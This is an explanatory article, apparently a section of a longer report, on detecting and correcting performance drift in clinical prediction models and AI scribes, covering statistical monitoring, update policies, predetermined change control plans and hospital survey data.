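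When performance appears to have fallen, Rotalinti and colleagues suggest first confirming the fall, then looking for changes in patients or measurements, and finally reviewing how staff define and record the outcome.

### Why tests of the inputs misfire

The usual tool for comparing inputs is a two-sample test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two groups of patients. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that fall below any one value. If 30% of last year's patients were under 50 and 45% of this week's are, the gap at age 50 is 15 percentage points. With 1,000 reference patients and 200 new ones, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the largest gap exceeds about 10.5 points.

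At the 5% significance level, 5% of tests raise an alarm when nothing has changed. A hospital that tests 40 inputs every week can therefore expect two false alarms a week (40 × 0.05). If the inputs are independent, 87% of weeks will have at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The hospital then has a false alarm in at most about one week in 20, but the gap needed for an alarm grows from 10.5 to 15 points, so it will miss more real changes.

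Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 5,000 patients in each group, a gap of less than 3 points is enough to trigger an alarm, even though an age shift that small may not affect anyone's care.

Another common measure, the population stability index (PSI), divides patients into groups, often ten, and compares the share in each:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

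Many companies treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as a sign of drift. With ten groups and 50 new patients, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 (9/50). *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 inputs and no drift. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, and on none with 300.

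Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms from other tests, but the study's detailed results are the same with and without it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on fewer than 2% of days, whereas 14 independent, uncorrected tests a day should have raised one on about half of days, so the software had probably already applied a correction. A hospital should check whether its own software does this before adding another correction.

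### Detectors on real scans and records

Even a correct alarm shows only that the data have changed, not that performance has. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two AI models that read chest X-rays. Each model condenses an image into 1,024 numbers and calculates its outputs from them. The researchers changed those numbers only in ways that cancel out in the final calculation, so every output stayed the same. A monitor of the numbers still raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

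When the researchers altered the images themselves, for instance by blurring them, the two monitors raised alarms in 97% and 52% of tests. The change in the average output probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, while a measure of the condensed numbers best predicted the loss of AUROC. The alarm rates would not carry over to a hospital, because the changes were artificial and both readers had failed the study's own accuracy requirement. The results still support monitoring outputs as well as inputs.

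Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The model's average AUROC across 14 findings hardly changed, but a detector that combined images and model outputs detected the first wave after a delay.

Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking performance alone is a poor way to detect drift. Missed drift does no harm if performance really holds, so the greater concern is that the average can hide a problem. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual diseases were the most likely to change.

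The detectors also needed many images. When the researchers raised the share of men, the combined detector found no significant change in samples of 500 images, even at the largest increase. With 4,000 images, it found a significant change only after a 40% increase. A large radiology department takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. Sensitivity also varied by age group. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, while patients over 65 required a 30% increase, and the researchers could not explain why.

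Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested ways to detect data shifts on records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They tried several methods on artificial changes and chose one that compares the model's outputs. On real data, it raised no alarm when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, but it did when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests.

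Those ordering changes coincided with large drops in AUROC for some groups, 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and as much as 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. The study's margins of error show how much results varied when the researchers retrained the model, not how much they might vary with different patients, so the losses in small groups are less certain than they look. A short comparison window can catch a brief change that a long one averages out. The researchers detected no shift from COVID-19 when they pooled the whole period, but they found one in April 2020 using a rolling 14-day comparison.

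Some published tests use changes that are much easier to detect than gradual drift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* reports that control charts could detect a change from adults' chest X-rays to children's in simulated monitoring of 100 images a day. A hospital that wants to detect gradual ageing among its patients needs evidence from tests on smaller changes.

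### A running chart of unexpected outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, a risk-adjusted CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart can find a deterioration sooner than an annual review. It adds points when a patient has the event and subtracts points when a patient does not, and the number of points depends on the patient's stated risk. The analyst first chooses the change to look for, such as a doubling of the odds. If p is the stated risk and R is the odds ratio, each patient contributes

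event: ln(R / (1 − p + Rp))

no event: ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

For doubled odds at a predicted risk of 10%, the denominator of each fraction is 1 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1. An event adds ln(2/1.1) = 0.598, and a non-event subtracts ln(1.1) = 0.095. At a predicted risk of 40%, an event adds only 0.357, because it is less surprising. The analyst resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. Otherwise, years of good results could push the sum so low that it would hide a later problem.

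Suppose five patients arrive, each with a predicted risk of 10%, and the first and last have the event. The running total rises to 0.60 after the first patient, falls to 0.50, 0.41 and 0.31 over the next three, and rises to 0.91 after the fifth. Ignoring resets, each patient lowers the total by an average of 0.026 if the model is right, and raises it by an average of 0.031 if the true odds are double those predicted (a true risk of 18%).

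The hospital investigates when the sum reaches an alarm limit. A low limit finds problems sooner but causes more false alarms. These approximate figures apply when every patient has a 10% risk:

| Alarm limit | Average number of patients between false alarms | Average number of patients before an alarm once the odds have doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 850 | 75 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 105 |
| 5 | 7,200 | 140 |

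With 100 such patients a week and a limit of 4, the hospital would have about two false alarms a year and would usually detect a doubling within two weeks of outcomes. Real patients' risks vary, so the analyst sets the limit by simulation. Software draws stated risks from past patients, randomly generates outcomes according to those risks, and runs the chart thousands of times. The analyst adjusts the limit until false alarms are few enough for staff to investigate, then repeats the simulation with doubled odds to see how long detection takes.

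This chart detects only predicted risks that are too low. The risks predicted by the kidney models and EuroSCORE became too high, and a hospital would need a second chart, designed to detect halved odds, to find that. At a predicted risk of 10%, a non-event would add 0.051 to the second chart and an event would subtract 0.642. Both charts also assume that the model was calibrated when monitoring began. If it was not, they will eventually raise an alarm about an error that was there from the start.

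### Small changes need many patients

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the true rate rises from 10% to 13%, the sum on the doubled-odds chart still falls by 0.005 per patient on average, so an alarm may take a very long time. The analyst can tune a chart to a smaller change, but any method will need more patients to detect it.

The standard error of an observed rate, which measures how far it typically varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the expected rate and n is the number of patients. With 1,000 patients and an expected rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so a rise to 13% is about 3.2 standard errors. With 200 patients it is 2.1 points, and the same rise is only 1.4 standard errors. A hospital that acts when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors above the expected rate would detect the rise about 86% of the time with 1,000 patients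 and about 31% of the time with 200.

A ward with 200 suitable patients a month would need five months to reach 1,000, and far longer for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of its patients. Hospitals that run the same version of a model can pool their results to get an answer sooner, but pooling can hide a fault at one hospital, such as a change in the units its laboratory uses.

### Outcomes that arrive late

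A check on a 90-day risk score is always at least three months out of date. A score that predicts heart disease over ten years cannot be fully checked until long after the hospital is likely to have replaced the model.

Incomplete follow-up can also distort the result. Suppose a model predicts death within 30 days, and an analyst checks the results ten days after the predictions were made. Some patients have already died, but none has yet survived 30 days. Counting only patients with a known outcome would give a death rate of 100%, while counting everyone else as a survivor would make the rate too low. The safe rule is to include only patients whose predictions were made at least 30 days ago, whether they died or survived.

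Tracking an earlier stand-in outcome shortens the wait. For the 30-day model, the hospital could track deaths within seven days or transfers to intensive care. But a stand-in can drift too: if intensive care runs short of beds, transfers will fall even though patients are just as ill. For image-reading models, radiologists can label a random sample of recent scans within days, though this takes up their time. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to collect such labels. A hospital that does this should still label a small sample on a fixed schedule, because some failures don't trigger an alarm.

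### When treatment makes a correct model look wrong

A model that helps doctors prevent an event will seem to have overstated the risk. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves it. The analyst expects 40 events and counts 20. The O:E ratio is 0.5, although every prediction was right about what would have happened without treatment. If the hospital recalibrates the model to predict 20%, and that is below its alert threshold, doctors may stop treating these patients, and their true risk will return to 40%.

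Treatment can also hide drift. If the untreated risk rises to 80% and treatment still halves it, 40 of every 100 patients have the event, and the model's prediction of 40% looks perfect. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) explain that the records alone cannot show whether performance has drifted, because nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

| Remedy | What it offers | What it costs |
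|---|---|---|
| Hide the score for a randomly chosen share of patients | A direct measure of risk without the model's influence | Some of those patients may miss treatment they needed |
| Adjust for the known effect of treatment | An estimate from existing records, with no one denied an alert | The estimate is wrong if the treatment works differently in these patients or the records are incomplete |
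| Study untreated patients, with more weight on those who resemble treated ones | An estimate that does not rely on trial results | It fails if doctors treat nearly everyone at high risk, or choose whom to treat for reasons the record omits |
| Define the score as the risk under current care | Ordinary calibration checks work again | A doctor may read a low score as a reason to stop the treatment that made it low |

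The first remedy gives the best evidence but can cause serious harm. If the hospital hides the score for 50 patients with a 40% risk and none of them gets the treatment, about 20 will have the event, compared with ten if they were treated. In practice, doctors would recognise and treat many of these patients anyway. That reduces the harm, but the hospital then measures the risk under ordinary care without the score rather than the untreated risk. Fifty patients are enough to distinguish a rate of 40% from 20%, but not from 35%. Hiding the score is easier to defend when nobody yet knows whether the alerts help.

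Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, propose prequential testing, in which software records each prediction before the outcome is known and compares the two as soon as the outcome is available. They suggest it as a possible solution for models whose use changes the data they are tested on, but say it needs more research. It would shorten delays, but a treated patient's record would still not show what would have happened without treatment.

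### Language models, and judges that drift

No later event shows whether a visit note was right or wrong, so the most direct check is a weekly audit in which clinicians review a random sample of notes against fixed criteria. If they review 50 notes a week and one note in 200 contains a dangerous omission, they will find about one every four weeks. Audits can therefore track common errors reasonably well, but may take many months to show a rise in rare, serious ones.

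Hospitals and vendors increasingly use AI judges to grade far more notes than clinicians could read. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that these judges can miss serious errors. In one study of eight judge designs, the judges detected added or altered facts well but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. In another study, judges that had to give a pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

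The judge's instructions can also affect the results. An audit of three commercial scribes began with a list of possible errors and used a judge to confirm them. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a dashboard showed those two figures in successive months, the scribes would appear to have become much worse, even though they had not changed.

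Smaller changes in the judge are easier to mistake for a change in the scribe. Suppose 10% of notes are faulty, and a judge fails 80% of the faulty notes and 5% of the good ones, or 12.5% of all notes. If the vendor updates the judge and it starts to fail 10% of the good notes, the overall failure rate rises to 17%, although the scribe is no worse. Missing a real decline is more dangerous. This can happen when a new version of the judge is more lenient and the scribe gets worse, because the overall failure rate may not change.

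Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend two checks to separate these cases. The team regularly has the judge grade a fixed set of old notes that clinicians have already marked, and clinicians mark a random sample of new notes.

| Judge's grades on the fixed old notes | Clinicians' verdicts on new notes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Steady | The judge has drifted |
| Steady | Worse | The scribe has got worse, or its cases have become harder |
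| Changed | Worse | Both have changed |

The fixed notes can't show whether the judge works on new kinds of cases. The fresh sample must therefore include notes the judge passed, and clinicians should assess the sampled notes before seeing its verdicts. Abou Mrad and colleagues also propose a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians disagree with the judge. An alarm would not identify the cause, so the team would have to review the scribe, the judge, its criteria and the mix of cases.

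The team can also use the fixed set to detect changes in the scribe itself, by having it write up the same old consultations again. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers repeated radiology exam questions after several months, and GPT-4, now an old model, chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes may have been random. The team therefore needs to know how much its own scribe's results normally vary, which it can measure by running the whole set several times on the first day.

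Independent audits matter most when a team also uses the judge to choose between versions of a scribe. If the judge overlooks missing instructions, a version that leaves them out may get the best grades, and grades can keep rising while the notes get worse. Some hospitals may also use a judge to block unsafe text before a doctor sees it. If such a judge drifts, switching it off removes a safeguard, so the team should first check that its replacement works.

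## Correcting drift and approving changes

When an alarm shows that something has changed, the hospital has to choose a response. The table lists the options from least to most intrusive. Refitting keeps the model's inputs and estimates new weights for them. Retraining rebuilds the model, often with new inputs or a different design.

| Response | Finding that points to it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
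| Fix the data feed | Missing values, a new unit or new codes appear just before performance falls | Earlier scores stay wrong until someone reruns them |
| Move the threshold | The stated risks are still accurate, but staff get too many alerts or the tool misses too many cases | Fewer false alarms mean more missed cases |
| Recalibrate | The AUROC is steady, but stated risks are too high or too low | Ranking stays as it was |
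| Refit | Ranking has worsened because some inputs now matter more or less | Needs many more events than recalibration |
| Retrain | Important inputs have disappeared, or care has changed so much that old patients are a poor guide | The result is a new model that needs full validation |
| Roll back | Performance fell just after an update, and the earlier version still works on current patients | The earlier version may have drifted too |
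| Switch off | The tool could do harm before anyone can fix it, or does no better than what would replace it | Staff have to take over its work at once |

If a fault is dangerous, the hospital should switch the system off before looking for the cause. An example is an image reader that starts marking most brain bleeds as normal.

In other cases it makes sense to start with the least intrusive response, because a more intrusive one can hide a simpler fault. In the invented example, the sepsis model received lactate in the wrong unit. A typical value of 18 mg/dL would reach it as 2, which lowers the log-odds of sepsis by 0.96 (16 × 0.06). An analyst who saw only that risks were too low might recalibrate by adding about 0.96 to every patient's log-odds. The average risk would look right again, but the model would still underestimate the risk for patients with the highest lactate. If someone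 later corrected the unit but left the recalibration in place, a patient with a true risk of 10% would get a score of 22%.

A hospital usually controls its own data feed and alert threshold, but the manufacturer of a commercial product normally has to make the larger changes. A hospital that wants to recalibrate such a product itself should first ask whether the regulator's authorisation would still cover the recalibrated product.

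### What replaces the tool

Before launch, the hospital should decide what staff will do if the tool is switched off. Nurses can replace a sepsis score with an early warning score based on pulse, breathing, blood pressure and other vital signs. Radiologists can read scans in order of arrival if they lose the image reader that prioritises them, and doctors can write their own notes without a scribe. These alternatives take more staff time. If a scribe saves five minutes on each of 600 consultations a day, the hospital will have to find another 50 hours of doctors' time each day without it, or see fewer patients.

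The tool also has to perform better than its replacement. There is no reason to keep a sepsis model on if it catches fewer cases than the nurses' score and raises as many false alarms. Staff need to know when the tool is off, because otherwise they may take the absence of alerts as reassurance.

The model can keep scoring in the background while its alerts are off. Data from those weeks are useful because they show patient outcomes that no alert has influenced.

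### When to update, and by how much

Jenkins and colleagues compare five policies for a model: never updating it, updating it when someone finds the time and money, updating it on a schedule, updating it when monitoring shows a need, and letting it adapt continuously. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, was revised under the second policy, after 13 years. QRISK, the British cardiovascular score, is updated yearly but can still drift between updates.

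A continuously adapting model responds fastest to drift, but each version can be tested on only a few patients before it changes again. Two patients with identical results could also get different risk estimates a week apart, which a doctor would find hard to explain. A fixed model is better for some purposes. For example, if a regulator compares hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were, the adjustment has to be the same for everyone.

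Even a newly updated model can be out of date. If the rate of an outcome rises steadily from 5% to 10% over five years, a model that weights all five years equally will predict about 7.5% on average, when the current rate is 10%. One solution that Jenkins and colleagues describe is to fit the model on all the data and then recalibrate it on the most recent part.

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) compared several ways to update models that estimated a COVID-19 patient's chance of surviving 28 days. They developed and first tested the models on 9,235 patients at Northwell Health, a group of hospitals in New York, then followed 25,677 more patients there through the later waves until spring 2022.

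They checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moved this window forward by 500 patients at a time, and updated a model whenever its calibration error exceeded 0.03. They measured the error with the integrated calibration index, the average gap between the stated risk and a smoothed curve of the observed rate. The table shows two of their three models: NOCOS, a regression they had designed, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

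| Update | NOCOS: calibration error | NOCOS: AUROC | XGBoost: calibration error | XGBoost: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.758 | 0.109 | 0.762 |
| Intercept only | 0.021 | 0.753 | 0.015 | 0.759 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.755 | 0.016 | 0.759 |
| Refit | 0.014 | 0.749 | 0.015 | 0.749 |
| More extensive refit | 0.019 | 0.758 | 0.017 | 0.736 |

Any update was far better than none, and the simplest did nearly as well as the most complex. Mortality fell by 12 percentage points, from 23% among the early patients to 11% among the later ones, which is about the same as the calibration error of the NOCOS model without updates. Most of the error was therefore in the overall level of risk, which an intercept update is enough to correct. The more extensive refit made XGBoost slightly worse at ranking patients.

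For the third model, a logistic regression, the researchers also tried a method that updated the model at every step, whether or not it needed updating. This method gave a calibration error of 0.024, higher than the 0.015 from recalibrating only when the error passed the limit.

These results come from one disease whose death rate fell quickly. They provide little evidence about models that no longer rank patients well, such as the Boston sepsis network that depended on old diagnosis codes.

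The 2,000-patient window also suited a large group of hospitals. At the later death rate, it would include about 220 deaths, enough for a sound calibration check. On its own, an average hospital among Northwell's 12 would have needed nearly the whole follow-up period to fill one window.

### How an update can do harm

Recalibrating on a small sample can make an accurate model worse. Suppose a model correctly predicts an average risk of 10%, and a ward recalibrates it every month on 200 patients. In about one month in three, chance alone will put the observed rate below 8% or above 12%, and the update will wrongly lower or raise every patient's predicted risk. With 2,000 patients, the observed rate would rarely differ from 10% by more than about 1.3 percentage points. A ward with few patients can avoid this problem by updating only when the error is too large to be explained by chance.

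An update can also improve a model's results for new patients while worsening them for a group it used to handle well. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, shows this with a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. The researchers trained the model first on scans taken after treatment and later added scans taken before surgery. They tested each version on the same 200 post-treatment scans using the Dice score, which ranges from 0 (no overlap between the model's outline and the expert's) to 1 (an exact match).

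The score peaked at 0.742, when the training data contained 1,150 post-treatment scans and 200 pre-surgery ones. It fell to 0.698 after the training data gained another 1,051 pre-surgery scans. Over the same rounds, the score on incoming scans rose from 0.892 to 0.931. A hospital that tested only on recent scans would have thought the model was improving.

The fall took place over five versions, and the largest single drop was 0.019. The researchers' rules blocked all five because a new version had to do at least as well as the last approved one. But Afdideh and colleagues found that a tolerance just above 0.019 would have let all five through, since each approval would have lowered the standard for the next. An absolute minimum of 0.676 would not have stopped them either. A plan that allows small losses therefore needs to compare each version with both its predecessor and a fixed reference,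 separately for each important group of patients.

The third danger is retraining on outcomes that the model's own alerts have changed. As with recalibration, the model may learn the lower risk of patients whom doctors treated after an alert, and stop sending alerts for similar patients. Their risk then rises again, and the next retraining restores the alerts. A hospital that retrains yearly could protect these patients only every other year.

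The opposite error is also possible. If alerts prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a sepsis diagnosis, the retrained model will flag more patients like those it flagged before. Jenkins and colleagues cite a warning that models can become hazardous in this way if nobody monitors them, but give no figures for how often this happens. The safest data for retraining come from periods when the alerts were off or from patients whose scores were hidden.

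### Approving changes before they happen

If a manufacturer needs a regulator's permission for every update, a drifting model may stay in use for months. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is meant to avoid this delay. The manufacturer describes its planned changes and tests when it first applies to sell the device, and the regulator authorises the plan along with the device.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its current approach in August 2025, in guidance that covers its three main routes to market for devices. A plan has three parts. The examples below are invented.

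| Part | What it contains | Example for a sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and its limits | Refit the weights once a year on recent adult inpatients, with the same inputs |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, make the change, test it and release it | Test on 1,000 new sepsis cases, and release only if sensitivity is at least 70% and PPV at least 15%, with minimums for each age group |
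| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control those risks | Recent data should improve calibration but could weaken results in small groups |

If a yearly refit passes these tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. It cannot release a version that fails. A change outside the description, such as having the score recommend an antibiotic, would need its own review even if it passed every test in the plan.

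The FDA guidance is not legally binding and leaves the hardest choices to the manufacturer. Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither US nor EU rules specify which measure should trigger an update or how large a loss of performance is acceptable. A hospital that buys a device with a PCCP should therefore ask to see the tests, because two plans for similar products could set very different standards.

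The EU AI Act has a narrower rule. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but this does not include changes that the provider planned at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. A medical device must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A planned update could therefore be exempt from reassessment under the AI Act but still need it under the Medical Device Regulation.

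Britain is about to adopt its own version through the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, which would let software manufacturers make planned changes without repeated assessments. Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* explains that the changes must stay within an approved plan and be supported by quality management, risk management and data from use. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, gives December 2026 as the proposed adoption date and June 2027 as the expected start.

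Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that a national commission has also recommended PCCPs. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The news report *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026) says the government has promised a full implementation plan by spring 2027.

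### What the UK regulator learned from real products

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tried out such plans in AI Airlock, its programme for working with manufacturers to see how its rules apply to their products. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that the technical type of a change does not determine how much the change matters.

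One of the products, DeepX AI, sorts skin lesions by their risk of cancer. Its developers explored having clinicians confirm its results less often. This would leave the model unchanged, but errors that clinicians used to catch could reach patients. By contrast, a new version of PANProfiler, which analyzes slides of bowel tissue, performed better but had the same purpose and risk class. Existing guidance did not make clear whether its developers could treat the update as a minor change.

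The most detailed plan came from Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that summarises patients' records at discharge. It covers changes to the prompt, the reference data, the monitoring settings and the foundation model (the general-purpose language model the tool is built on). Each type of change has its own trigger, required evidence and human sign-off. The team continuously monitors summaries for invented statements, support in the source text and completeness, and a planned change can go ahead only if it passes set limits on the same measures. Using the same measures helps because the team already knows how much they vary in an ordinary week.

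MHRA also warns against setting limits based on changes that are statistically detectable but clinically unimportant. But Eye2Gene helps identify inherited eye diseases that are so rare that a serious fall in its performance may not be statistically detectable. Genetic tests also often fail to confirm the diagnosis. Eye2Gene's developers may have to review individual errors instead of waiting for a clear trend.

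The new rules will not cover everything. The UK provisions apply only to devices that an outside body must assess, which excludes the lowest risk class. AI scribes are a difficult case in Europe too. The Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether they are medical devices, though opinion is moving towards treating them as such.

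### AEGIS: eleven rounds of updates to a sepsis model

AEGIS is an attempt to turn a change plan into rules that software can apply. Besides the brain tumour model, Afdideh and colleagues tested it on a sepsis model, using public records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital. The system keeps three datasets:

- The **training set** grows with every round.
- The **golden set** of 4,067 patients never changes, and every new version has to pass a test on it.
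- The **drifting set** is the newest batch of patients. It serves first as a test and then joins the training set.

Each round produces a new version of the model. The main rules, in order, are:

1. **Reject** the version if its sensitivity on the golden set is below 0.65.
2. Send it to **clinical review** if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
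3. Give **conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if 30% to 70% of 34 monitored inputs have shifted in the newest batch.
4. Otherwise, **approve** it.

A separate alarm for the version already in use goes off if its sensitivity on the newest batch is below 0.65 or well below its result on the golden set, or if more than 90% of the monitored inputs have shifted. An earlier version of the paper by Afdideh and colleagues explains how the researchers prepared each batch.

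| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Inputs shifted | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First 8,134 patients | 0.723 | 0% | Approve | No |
| 1–5 | About 1,626 more patients each time | 0.742–0.753 | 0% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 41% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | 3,000 patients from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0% | Clinical review | No |
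| 8 | 100 patients with badly distorted values | 0.697 | 100% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | 3,000 patients from the first hospital | 0.824 | 3% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted values and diagnoses | 0.428 | 100% | Reject | Yes |

The researchers designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce each possible decision, so the results show that the software follows its rules but not that it would catch real faults. They describe the thresholds as illustrative. The model also used data from each patient's whole stay, including the length of stay, so its sensitivity does not measure how well it would work as an early warning.

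The result in round 8 was "Approve plus alarm" because the new version did well enough on the golden set, while the version in use failed on the newest patients. Afdideh and colleagues argue that the alarm strengthens the case for releasing the new version. That doesn't follow here, because the new version had learned from only 100 distorted records among about 21,000, and its approval rested on the undistorted golden set. It would probably have failed on the distorted patients too. The researchers had multiplied the values by five and added a large constant, which resembles a unit error, so the right response in a hospital would have been to fix the data feed.

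Round 8 was approved even though its sensitivity was 0.026 below the first version's, a bigger loss than the 0.021 that sent round 7 to review. The paper attributes the approval to a "gold-standard deferral" in the full system. The plan needs to give a clear clinical reason for any exception that lets a worse result through.

The limit of 0.015 is also too small for the test to measure. If about 9% of the golden set had sepsis, as in the first training set, it contained about 360 cases, and a sensitivity of 70% would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers randomly resampled the test patients 1,000 times, round 7 got the same decision in only 59% of the samples. They recommend confidence intervals for smaller samples, but they are also needed here because the limit is so tight.

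The changes in sensitivity may be due more to the threshold than to the model. The AUROC stayed between 0.912 and 0.924 in every round, so the model was still ranking patients well even in the last round, when sensitivity fell to 0.428. Specificity in that round was 0.999, and the model was sending hardly any alerts. The software sets a new threshold after each retraining, and in round 10 it did so using corrupted diagnoses. Rejection was the right decision, but a hospital that looked only at sensitivity might have discarded a model that needed a new threshold.

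Afdideh and colleagues ran one test on real differences, comparing batches of patients from the two hospitals. The share of shifted inputs never reached the 30% limit with batches of 100 patients, but reached it 11% of the time with 200 and every time with 500. Batches from the first hospital produced no false alarms. Although the hospitals were the same, the average share rose from 15% with 100 patients to 54% with 1,000, because larger samples make smaller differences detectable. A plan has to fix the batch size along with the limit, or a month with more patients will look like drift.

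The rules also leave a gap. A new version gets conditional approval if 40% of inputs have shifted but full approval if 80% have, and an 80% shift may not set off the alarm. The researchers left this gap on purpose to keep decisions from flipping near a boundary. A safer rule would keep the closer monitoring for any shift above 30%.

### When the vendor changes the language model

A company that hosts a language model can replace it on its own schedule, and the hospital may notice only a change in the wording of its notes. Manufacturers in AI Airlock told the MHRA that changes in such models can be hard to trace to a particular event.

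A newer model can be better overall but worse at something a hospital relies on. GPT-5, for example, was more accurate than GPT-4o on exam questions but worse at abstaining when no option was right. Published comparisons of this kind mostly use exam questions, so a hospital has to measure the effect of a model change on its own notes or summaries.

The first protection is version pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of the model instead of a general name that the vendor can redirect. Pinning prevents unexpected replacements, but the vendor can still retire the version, and pinning may not cover the filters and standing instructions around the model. The hospital should also pin its own prompt, because wording that suits one version may work badly with the next.

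Before switching versions, the hospital can run both on a fixed set of past cases and have clinicians mark the results without knowing which version wrote them. Suppose that in 300 cases, both versions make a serious error in 10, only the old one does in 12, and only the new one does in four. Serious errors fall from 22 to 14. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to four would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Clinicians should also read the four new errors. If all four omit an allergy, the hospital may reasonably refuse the new version even though it makes fewer serious errors overall.

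Even a test on 300 cases can miss rare errors. If the new version makes no errors of a certain kind in those cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A hospital that writes 600 notes a day could then have six such errors a day.

Silent running tests the new version on current patients. Both versions process every case, but staff see only the old version's output. MHRA's findings on TORTUS, an AI scribe, show why this step is worthwhile. A safeguard built to stop users from pushing the scribe beyond its purpose worked in simulated tests but had no significant effect on real consultations, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the scribe. A second safeguard, which removes invented statements, worked in both settings. Signs of content outside the scribe's purpose, such as material that went beyond documentation, appeared in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards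 and 20% with them.

Silent running does not show how doctors will respond to the new output, so a hospital can start with one department and keep the old version available for the others.

Switching to a new model needs more testing the more it differs from the old one. The Safe Summarisation plan treats a change of foundation model as major or minor depending on whether the new one is from the same family and reasons in the same way. This is a sensible starting point, but a small update within a family can change how a model handles missing information, so even minor changes should be tested on the fixed cases.

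This work may take longer than vendors allow. If a clinician needs 10 minutes to mark each output, marking 300 cases in two versions takes 100 hours, and any silent running adds to that. The contract should guarantee several months' notice before a version is retired, a period in which both versions are available, and notice of changes to filters or standing instructions. It should also specify who pays for the tests and who can stop a release. According to Mondaq, the UK commission recommends that contracts divide such responsibilities clearly between manufacturers and health care providers.

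A hospital can roll back only while the old version still exists. After that, if the new version fails, the hospital has to use another model or go back to working by hand. Running the fixed cases on a second vendor's model once or twice a year would show in advance whether that model is good enough to take over.

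## Who does this work, and whether patients benefit

Every check described so far takes staff time, and hospitals differ widely in how many they carry out. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey in which 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, such as risk scores, within their record software. Of those users, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on local data, 74% had tested for bias and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after launch. Fewer did so for all or most of their models:

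| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Checked after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| More than 400 beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Belonging to a hospital group makes more difference than a hospital's size, probably because a group can share its analysts. But the survey question allowed tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a member hospital could count a test that its group ran elsewhere. That test would not reveal a fault at the member hospital itself, such as one caused by its laboratory changing units.

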